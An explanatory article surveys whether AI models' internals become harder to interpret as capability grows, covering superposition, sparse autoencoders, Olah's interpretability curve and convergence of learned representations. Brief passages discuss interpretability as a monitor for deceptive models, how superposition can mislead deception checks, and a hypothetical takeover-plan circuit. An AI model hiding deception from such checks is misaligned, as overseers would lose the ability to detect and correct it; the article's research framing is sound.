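# Whether AI models' internals become harder for people to read as the models grow more capable

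## What it means for a model's internals to be readable

Modern AI systems are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those rules by examining the network's parts and the computations they perform. An open question in the field is whether this gets harder as models grow more capable.

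Researchers can test their methods only on existing models, but much of the hope for the field concerns future ones. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay of October 2026, describes a hypothetical "brain scan" that would run constantly and show whether a deployed model is deceiving its users. A deceptive model can do more harm if it is more capable, so the scan would matter most on models stronger than those it was developed on. Researchers cited in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* fear that catastrophic malfunction will become more likely if models keep growing more capable without becoming easier to interpret.

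### The basic terms

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network, and its activation is the number it takes on a given input. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, some neurons in an early layer detect curved lines at one particular angle. The activation of one of these neurons is high on a photograph with a curve at that angle and low on one with only straight edges. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

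A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction in a layer's activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" produces the vector for "queen", as if gender had its own direction. In this model, a layer's activation vector is a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is present. Sometimes a feature's direction coincides with a single neuron, which makes that neuron easy to read.

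Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020). Cammarata argued in October 2026 that this neuron detects pointed shapes. Polysemantic neurons make a computation harder to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

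Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues saw something like it in InceptionV1, where one layer had a clean car detector and the next spread the car feature across neurons that mostly detected dogs. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in a tiny network with five features and only two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they occurred rarely, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation of it.

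A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations to separate overlapping features. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions that belong to the nonzero entries. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction matches one feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on that network's early layers revealed curve detectors that people could not see by looking only at neurons.

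A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one InceptionV1 circuit, a car detector draws on earlier features for wheels in the lower part of the image patch and windows in the upper part.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property chosen in advance. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the example of a "cat direction". If the model's activations lie close to it, the model is probably processing something about cats, regardless of its output. The essay adds that this reveals little about how the model would answer a hard question in veterinary medicine. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, a probe may also correlate with a concept that the model never uses, so researchers also delete or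 alter the suspected direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Four things that "readable" can mean

A part of a model is readable to the extent that a person, with the tools available, can correctly state what it represents or does. When people ask whether a whole model is readable, they may be asking whether its single units can be described, how much work it takes to read, how much of it can be explained, or how closely its concepts match human ones. A model can be readable in some of these senses but not others.

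The most familiar sense of readability is description, meaning whether a person can say what one neuron or feature does. How often they can depends on how strict their standard is. Olah and colleagues applied a strict one to curve detectors. They generated images that maximise the neuron's activation, looked at the real photographs that activate it most, drew synthetic curves, and rotated images to see the next detector in the family take over. Then they read the algorithm off the incoming weights, checked which later neurons use the output, and set the weights of a replacement by hand. Even so, they acknowledged that they might have missed a rare second trigger. Under a looser standard, a person looks at a handful of examples and writes a label. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's recent claims about language models rest on too loose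 a definition of a single-meaning neuron, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports.

Workload is the number of units somebody has to read. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) estimates that SAEs for frontier models, the most capable of their day, may need dictionaries of tens or hundreds of millions of features. Making each feature easier to describe can increase the workload. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) consider the extreme case of a dictionary with one entry per datapoint, where each entry would be easy to describe but there would be far too many to read.

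Coverage is the share of the model's behaviour or internal activity that the descriptions account for. In a 2019 forum discussion, Gabriel Goh, then a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, proposed a demanding test of coverage, in which an interpretable version of a network should be able to replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Olah has raised the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter". Even a full set of labels for single neurons would leave out what the neurons do together. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires along with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world.

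Readability also depends on whether people have a concept for what the model represents. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the usual theory doesn't rule out a network that splits cleanly into features, many of which correspond to nothing humans find interpretable. But people can learn concepts they lack. InceptionV1 contains detectors for places where fine texture on one side meets smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected these detectors and were confused by them at first, but thought them simple and elegant after seeing that they help find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

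One model can be more readable than another in one of these senses and less readable in another. In a hypothetical example, a small model has 1,000 units, of which a reader can correctly describe 500, and a large model has a million, of which the reader can describe 900,000. The share of units the reader can describe is higher in the large model, at 90% rather than 50%. But the number that nobody can describe is also higher, at 100,000 rather than 500, and at five minutes a unit, the large model takes about 83,000 hours to read, or some forty years of full-time work, compared with about 83 hours for the small one. The large model is therefore more readable for someone who wants to know whether a typical unit makes sense, but not for someone searching for one hidden mechanism that could be anywhere in the model. Coverage could be higher or lower in the large model, depending on how much of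 its behaviour runs through the units that nobody can describe.

### What has to be held apart

"As models grow more capable" could refer to scale (a model's size, training data or training compute) or to capability (how well it performs tasks). The two usually rise together, but not always. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, has roughly twelve times as many parameters as InceptionV1 but performs worse. If InceptionV1 is easier to read, as Olah thinks, that is some evidence that more capable models are easier to read, but not that larger ones are.

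It is not clean evidence about capability either, because the two networks also differ in architecture, which affects whether it makes sense to read individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues argue that if you apply any invertible linear transformation to a space of word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, the model behaves identically, but each coordinate now means something else. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. When a network applies an activation function to each coordinate separately, the coordinates become special, and there is some reason to expect features to line up with them.

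How much of a model people can read also depends on their tools. InceptionV1's weights did not change between 2020 and 2024, but people could read more of it in 2024 because they had SAEs. So when an old model and a new one seem to differ in readability, the cause can be the methods used or the hours researchers have spent on each, rather than the models themselves.

### Olah's curve

The best-known picture of how readability changes with capability is a curve that Chris Olah drew, which plots a model's interpretability against its strength. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), a summary of Olah's thinking from when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI.

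The curve starts high because people can understand very simple models, such as linear regression, by reading their coefficients. It then drops into what people now call the valley of confused abstractions. Olah suggested that middling models can't express the concepts they need, so they use muddled substitutes. For example, a network too weak to represent "dog" might rely on a mixture of fur texture and grass. With more capacity, models can express the proper concepts, and the curve climbs towards "crisp abstractions" at around human-level performance. Past that point it falls again, as models adopt concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien to people.

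A commenter asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, would sit on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate, but he supposed that it has abstractions human players lack and hoped that people could still learn them with effort. He described the final downward slope as representing concepts that are very useful once internalised but take more and more work to internalise. Hubinger suspected that even this decline occurs only because the reader is an unaided human, and that an overseer with AI assistance might not face it.

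Olah was optimistic about interpretation, but he didn't claim it would take little work. He compared full interpretation to reverse compilation, which recovers readable source code from a finished program, and accepted that the result might be as long as the Linux kernel. He thought the result would be faithful and that humans could understand it if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, found the evidence for the climb weak. He wrote that image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to reason about these concepts with confidence without knowing how the network constructs them. He added that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover. For example, neuroscientists struggle to find the details of human concepts in neural wiring.

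Olah later wrote, in a comment under the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, that "people shouldn't take this graph too seriously" because he had made it as a vague intuition for a talk in about 2017. He still saw some empirical trend behind the curve, based on observations he called qualitative and unsystematic. In these observations, a model with no hidden layer that classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks for digits or small photographs are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet is noticeably easier, with quite a few neurons that a human can interpret, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

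He also no longer held to a single explanation, and suspected a mixture. One possible cause was still that weak models have confused concepts. Another was overfitting, where a model memorises particular training examples. AlexNet and InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, a harder dataset of photographs that leaves less room for overfitting. The more readable models might have less superposition, or overfitting might itself cause superposition, since features for very specific cases are rarely active and so pack together well. The pattern might also be a quirk of vision models, perhaps only of the ones he had studied.

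In an exchange reproduced in the forum post, Nanda said he was not convinced the valley exists, at least in language. Tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but researchers later found that tiny transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) are fairly easy, and that a one-layer transformer is easier than a large one. The post's author replied that this could still fit the curve if current language models were still in the valley. That may be so, but a curve that allows any amount of further decline before the recovery is difficult to test. Olah's comment partly supports Nanda's view. He thought superposition was the main driver for language models, and that their case was quite different from vision because language features tend to be much sparser.

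Another commenter asked whether the problem might be what the vertical axis measures. People can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. If the axis measures the share of a model's abilities that people can explain, the curve for language models may fall from the start, as Nanda says. If it measures the total amount of ability that people can explain, the curve for the same models could rise.

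## The theoretical case that capable models become harder to read

Olah offered his curve as an intuition. More explicit arguments that readability falls as capability rises start from what makes a model good at its task. Such a model compresses its data, fits many features into limited space, has a vast number of interacting parts and, past some point, may draw distinctions that people don't. Researchers could test each argument's predictions on models of different strengths.

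### Compression

The more accurately someone can predict the next symbol in a message, the more they can compress the message by giving likely symbols short codes and unlikely symbols long ones. A perfectly compressed message looks like random bits, because a better code could use any remaining pattern to shorten it further. A highly capable model's activations might look like noise for the same reason.

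Suppose a source emits four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A plain code uses two bits for each: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A better code writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. Its average length is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits per symbol, and no lossless code for this source can have a shorter average. The average number of 1s is (1/4 × 1) + (1/8 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) = 0.875 per symbol, so half of the output bits are 1s. In the plain code only five bits in sixteen are 1s, a pattern an eavesdropper might notice.

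The better code's output is statistically the same as fair coin flips, so an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the symbols from the bits alone. But anyone with the four-line table can decode all of it. For example, 010110 can only mean A, B, C, because no codeword is the beginning of another.

Random-looking activations are therefore hard to read only if the decoding table is long or hard to work out. The table can be long if the symbols depend on one another, because giving codewords to whole blocks of symbols can then save more bits, and a table for blocks of ten has 4¹⁰ lines, or about a million. But interpretability researchers have more to work with than an eavesdropper. They can feed a model any input and record its activations, which is like seeing the message and the code side by side. With the four-symbol code, someone who saw both would know the whole table once each symbol had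 appeared. With a neural network, a person can learn the code for each feature separately if the codes for combinations of features are built from the codes for their parts. Otherwise, every combination needs its own line in the table.

Some evidence suggests that better language models compress better. Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* describes how tens of terabytes of training text end up in a model of a few gigabytes, which can only approximately reconstruct that text. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) compared language models with the information bottleneck bound, a theoretical limit on how little information a representation can keep about its input and still make the predictions it needs to. They found that pre-training brings models close to this bound. Across model families, how close a model's compression was to optimal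 also helped predict its benchmark performance.

This supports the premise of the compression argument but not its conclusion. The bound concerns how much information a representation holds, not how that information is arranged. An invertible transformation can make individual coordinates meaningless without changing the amount of information. This kind of compression could even make a model easier to read, since a model that discards irrelevant detail leaves less to explain.

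Training also doesn't directly reward short codes. It minimises prediction error, and the activation vectors have a fixed width, so the model gains nothing by using fewer bits. Later layers must also decode what earlier layers write, and each can do only a little computation. Elhage and colleagues argue that this favours storing features as directions, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction with one weighted sum, while a more complicated code would take several layers to decode. This is a good reason to doubt that activations will come to resemble random bits. People may still find them hard to read, because someone who doesn't know the weights can't tell which directions in a vector of 10,000 numbers represent features.

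Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of activations, can test the argument. If compression makes capable models harder to read, a probe for a given property should need more labelled examples, or reach lower accuracy, on models that compress better. If the need to decode information with little computation matters more, probes should do at least as well on more capable models.

### Superposition

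A layer of fixed width has to hold everything later layers use, so it still has to fit a lot into a small space. In the toy network that Elhage and colleagues studied, the input x is a list of n feature values. The network compresses it into m numbers, h = Wx, and then approximates the original list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is an adjustable offset. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the features the researchers designate as important.

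The simplest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, h is positive and the network recovers x₁ from it. If only the second is active, h is negative and the network flips the sign to recover x₂. If both are active at the same strength, they cancel and the network loses both. If each feature is independently active on half of inputs, both are active on a quarter of them. If each is active on 1% of inputs, both are active on only one in 10,000, so sharing a dimension causes far less interference when features are rare.

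Wider layers have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. When one feature is active, a measurement along another feature's direction picks up a false signal, called interference, equal to the dot product of the two directions. For random directions of unit length in a layer of width m, interference averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√m, which is about 0.03 when m is 1,000 and 0.01 when m is 10,000. If k features are active at equal strength, their false signals partly cancel, and the typical total is √(k/m). With 100 active features, the total is about 0.32 in the narrower layer and 0.1 in the wider one.

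Interference makes even basic methods less reliable. One could check a model for manipulation by comparing its activations with those it produces on known examples of deception, but Elhage and colleagues warn that unrelated features can overlap enough to make a resemblance misleading. Superposition also makes it hard to list all of a model's features. Elhage and colleagues want such a list as a step towards showing that a model contains no harmful circuit of a given type, rather than merely that nobody has found one.

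Even establishing how much interference there is takes a lot of computation. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview about proving things about networks, Gross explains that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but that it takes a lot of work to verify how close to perpendicular a given collection is. Checking every pair among a million features would take about 500 billion comparisons.

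Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with enough scale, stay constant as a share of features, or increase. The answer depends partly on how many features are active at once. In their toy networks, where each feature kept the same frequency, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. They connect this to a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. By that result, the number of dimensions, m, must be at least proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active at once. If every feature keeps the same frequency, k grows along with n, and n can grow only in proportion to m. But if larger models add rarer and rarer features, so that k stays roughly fixed, the bound allows n to grow exponentially with m.

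Language seems to have many rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with modest public profiles, including several of the researchers themselves, who are presumably mentioned less than once per million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how widening a crowded layer affects its error. They used a similar toy network but controlled the amount of superposition by changing how training adjusts the length of each feature's vector. By default, one feature was active at a time on average. With weak superposition, the network ignored rare features, and nearly all of its error came from them. With strong superposition, it represented all the features, and its error came from their overlaps. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the largest overlap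 can't fall below about 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. About m²/2 features could keep their overlaps near this minimum, and any others overlapped more. The error depends on squared overlaps, so it fell in proportion to 1/m, unless a few features were much more common than the rest.

For a layer with 1,000 dimensions, m²/2 is 500,000 features, and for one with 10,000 dimensions it is 50 million. At five minutes a feature, a person would need about 42,000 hours to read all the features in the smaller layer and about 4.2 million hours for the larger one. The typical overlap between features falls from 0.03 to 0.01. If real models filled this capacity, widening them would make each feature easier to isolate but the full set far more work to read. However, m²/2 is a limit on how many features can fit with small overlaps, not an estimate of how many a real model has learned.

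Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured how much the vectors for different tokens overlapped in the model's output layer. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the toy network's exponent of 1.

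These results fit the theory but don't settle much about readability. Random vectors have an average squared overlap of 1/m too, so that pattern alone doesn't show training arranged the vectors carefully. Tokens are known in advance, unlike the abstract features that researchers hope to find in a model's middle layers. Liu and colleagues mention another toy model that predicts the same relationship between error and width, but there it arises because many noisy parameters do the same task and their errors average out. They also note that models between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters seem to grow mainly by adding layers, so an argument about width may have little bearing on them.

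Developers could change the amount of superposition without changing a model's size. Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition might let small models match larger ones, which would give developers a reason to increase it. But some efficient designs might reduce it. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and activates only a few blocks on each input. Elhage and colleagues expect such a model to have less superposition, because a neuron for a rare topic uses little computation while its block is inactive.

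To test the argument, researchers could train sparse autoencoders on models of increasing width and count the dictionary entries needed to reconstruct each model's activations to the same accuracy. If larger models keep adding rare features, the number of entries should grow faster than the width, even as the entries overlap less. This assumes that superposition occurs in real language models, a claim Cammarata rejects.

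### Complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to trying to explain a model through its parts. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. People rarely understand such systems by working up from the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They add that complexity makes AI models more powerful, which implies that stronger models will tend to be more opaque.

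Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily keep in mind may be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point about recognising pedestrians, saying that if simple rules could do it, somebody would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation must leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

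Their point about unusual cases is hard to answer. A summary that is correct on 99.9% of inputs could still miss the one input that triggers harmful behaviour. The size comparison is less convincing as evidence of a trend. A model a thousand times smaller would still take up gigabytes, about a million times the size of the paragraph. So the comparison suggests that almost no modern network fits in a paragraph, but not that readability keeps falling as models improve.

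An explanation can also be longer than a paragraph. Olah compares a full explanation to the Linux kernel, which is large, but programmers can study it one piece at a time. According to Elhage and colleagues, people can do the same with a network if it decomposes into features that each mean the same thing whichever other features are active. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that networks work this way. They point out that a model often keeps much of its behaviour after someone removes entire layers, and conclude that the organisation of the components matters more than any component alone. But if a model barely needs some of its layers, its file size also exaggerates how much there is to explain.

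Many questions about a model don't require a full explanation. According to *a framing for interpretability*, compressing a network means choosing which signal matters and discarding the rest as noise, and for many questions the signal has fewer dimensions than the model has parameters. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept something similar, since they favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a high-level property, such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. Their argument is therefore mainly against reading models from the bottom up.

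The online essay *The limited upside of interpretability* makes a more extreme version of the argument. It claims that highly capable AI systems will probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can predict how they will behave in their environment, and the most efficient way to find out is to run them. The essay argues that they will resemble ecosystems, which ecologists usually have no shortcut for predicting. Astronomers do have one for the Earth's orbit, since they can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without simulating every moment in between.

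Commenters on the essay objected that useful predictions can be much coarser than this. One pointed out that nobody can predict each move of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, but someone who roughly understood how it worked could predict that it would win. Another said the argument would also imply that people are unpredictable, although knowing a person's goals and habits tells you a lot about what they will do. A commenter who sided with the essay replied that detecting the few kinds of misalignment researchers can currently imagine is not enough, because lethal outcomes could arise from a system's interactions with the outside world and never be visible in its internals.

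Even if the essay is right, readability may not keep falling. The ecologists it quotes conjecture that predictability declines with complexity only up to some threshold, perhaps quite a low one. They also say that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight. Correctly describing what a part of a model does is more like explaining behaviour in hindsight than forecasting everything the model will do.

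Researchers could test the complexity argument by fixing the length of an explanation, or the hours spent producing it, and measuring its coverage. If the argument is right, coverage will fall as models become more capable, with the biggest losses on unusual inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to carry out a particular task, but these neurons performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. This failure fits the argument, but results from one model can't establish a trend.

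### Concepts beyond human ones

Even if researchers could isolate every feature in a model and had time to inspect them all, they might not recognise some of them, because training rewards any distinction that improves prediction, whether or not people have a concept for it. Suppose half the patients with a certain diagnosis will recover. Someone who knows only the diagnosis has one bit of uncertainty about each patient's outcome. If a pattern in blood tests divides the patients into two equal groups with recovery rates of 90% and 10%, knowing a patient's group reduces that uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. Training a model to predict recovery would reward it for using this pattern, even if no doctor had ever noticed it.

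A model that predicts worse than human experts can improve by learning distinctions that the experts already make. Once it has learned the useful ones, the argument goes, it can only keep improving by finding distinctions the experts don't make. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. If it discovered a chemical structure that helped it make predictions, people might not understand it at first. A post on Synthesis AI's company blog goes further, describing superhuman models' concepts as too complex for a human to understand, though Olah was more hopeful that people could learn them.

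Outperforming human experts is not enough to show that a model has alien concepts. The model could instead apply familiar concepts more accurately, combine more of them at once, or search through more possibilities. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic without any concepts that mathematicians lack.

An unfamiliar concept may also be easy to explain. If the pattern in the blood tests turned out to be a high level of one protein and a low level of another, a doctor could learn it in a minute. It would be much harder to learn if it depended on small differences in 300 measurements and had no shorter description in terms that doctors know. So the argument holds only if models find new distinctions and the most useful remaining ones are too complicated for people to learn. Getting better at prediction doesn't guarantee the second condition.

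There is also no single level of capability at which models stop using human concepts. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* remarked that GPT-3, an early large language model, was already superhuman in some respects, which makes it hard to place on Olah's curve. A model could have familiar concepts in one domain and strange ones in another. Small regularities of style and spelling that human readers seldom notice also help in predicting text, so a language model could develop unfamiliar features long before it reasons better than people.

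Researchers could look for such concepts one domain at a time by finding features that experts can't describe but whose removal makes the model's predictions worse. They could then check whether these features become more common as the model overtakes the experts. They could also try to teach the features to experts and record how long it takes. Some features may make no sense to people only because the tools separated them badly, since a mixture of ordinary features can look like an alien concept. Chess and protein models are well suited to these tests because some of them already outperform people.

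## The case that capable models converge on human-readable concepts

If there are only a few good ways to describe the world, capable models should settle on much the same concepts as people, and their internals should become more familiar to us as they improve. The worry that models will outgrow human concepts rests on the assumption that there are many good ways. The theoretical argument for convergence concerns which facts about something still matter far away from it, and the empirical argument relies on measurements of how similar trained models are to one another.

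### Natural abstractions

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that for most physical systems, everything relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. He gives the example of a gear, which consists of a huge number of atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs to know only the angle through which the gear has turned.

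Chaos is one reason to expect people and capable models to use the same concepts. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about where they started grow until nobody can predict where any of them is. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed. Anything that learns to predict how the box affects its surroundings, whether a person or a neural network, will therefore have a use for those three quantities and little use for other details about the balls.

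Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that these small summaries exist for most systems. The second, convergence, is that many kinds of learner find approximately the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people already use, such as trees and cars. If convergence held without human-compatibility, models would agree with one another on concepts that people lack. Wentworth regards human-compatibility as an empirical question, and planned to test it by computing the summaries in a realistic simulation and checking whether people recognise them.

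A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* accepted that the world has useful abstractions but doubted they are unique, since competing schools of scientists can describe the same phenomenon differently. If several sets of concepts work about equally well, a model could learn one that people don't use. The commenter still hoped there would be few enough sets that people could search through them and find the human one.

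### What natural latents guarantee

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned part of the hypothesis into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be sure that Bob's latent contains enough information to work out hers.

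Alice's latent must satisfy two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that once you know the latent, neither observation gives you any further information about the other. Redundancy means that you can work out the latent from either observation alone. Temperature comes very close to satisfying both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. You can find the temperature of both chunks by measuring either one, and once you know it, the exact motion of the molecules in one chunk gives you no further information about those in the other.

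Suppose Alice's latent is temperature. Either chunk reveals the temperature, so the two chunks share that information. Bob's latent only has to satisfy mediation, but that requires it to carry all the information the chunks share. It must therefore determine the temperature, even if Bob has no concept of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a latent without redundancy is not guaranteed to be determined by Bob's. Bob could use the full state of either chunk as his latent, so Alice's latent has that guarantee only if it can be recovered from each chunk alone.

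This choice of latent also shows that the theorem guarantees little about readability. If Bob tracks the position and speed of every molecule in one chunk, he can calculate the temperature, but no single part of his latent represents it. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the calculation is or how much else his latent contains. If Bob's latent also satisfies redundancy, the two latents carry the same information, but someone still has to work out how to translate between them.

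Natural latents, which satisfy both conditions, don't always exist. Two sisters' heights are related, and their parents' genes might explain the whole relationship, but nobody can work out the parents' genes from one sister's height. Most interesting natural latents are approximate, and the guarantee weakens gradually as the approximation gets worse. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The majority result is usually the same in both batches, and seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

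The theorem applies only partly to highly capable models, because its assumption of identical predictions fails wherever a model predicts better than people do. Alice and Bob may disagree about other observations, so the theorem can still apply to observations that people and a superhuman model predict identically, but not to the concepts that give the model its advantage. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity will represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, but they offer this as an intuition rather than a result.

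### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) looked for convergence in trained models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks approach a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, even if some learn only from images and others only from text.

Researchers can compare a vision model with a language model by checking which inputs each treats as similar, even though the models have different neurons and their activations can't be compared number by number. Huh and colleagues did this with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest vectors in a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten other captions with the closest vectors in a language model. The score is the share of the ten neighbouring images whose captions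 are also among the ten neighbouring captions, averaged over all the image-caption pairs.

Better language models were more similar to vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, so on average the two shared fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this score and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

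"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. The paper also proves a result for an idealised world in which every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, corresponds to exactly one event. In that world, a model trained to tell which observations occur close together learns a vector for each observation. The inner product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, the natural logarithm of how many times more often the two events occur together than chance predicts. If barking occurs near the appearance of a dog 50 times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is about 3.9. Because this value depends only on the events, models trained on pictures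 and on text would learn the same one.

In practice, images and text don't always carry the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may fail to convey a total solar eclipse. They found that scores rose with more detailed captions, as would be expected if missing information were part of the problem.

Even a model with a perfect score could have unreadable neurons, because rotating all of its vectors together mixes their coordinates but leaves every point with the same neighbours. This kind of convergence is evidence about whether people have concepts for what a model represents, but much weaker evidence about how easily they can find those concepts in it.

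### Whether the trend survived

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities between inputs, gives higher scores to wider models. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match, and deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance.

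To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that images no longer matched their captions, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected CKA scores showed no systematic increase with size. The correlation between nearest-neighbour similarity and capability stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

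In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the agreement on neighbours is detailed. The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images are the nearest 1%, so two models may choose the same neighbours for a photograph of a car simply because there are few other cars. Among millions of images, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million, the score for one combination of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure can detect fine agreement where it exists.

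When Koepke and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours in a set of a million pairs, better language models no longer matched the vision model more closely. The trend returned when they counted the nearest 1% instead. They argue that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found is agreement at this coarser level.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer ones no longer followed the earlier trend, and their similarity to the vision model levelled off. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by text prediction or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They kept the vision model fixed, so they didn't test whether improving the language and vision models together would increase their similarity.

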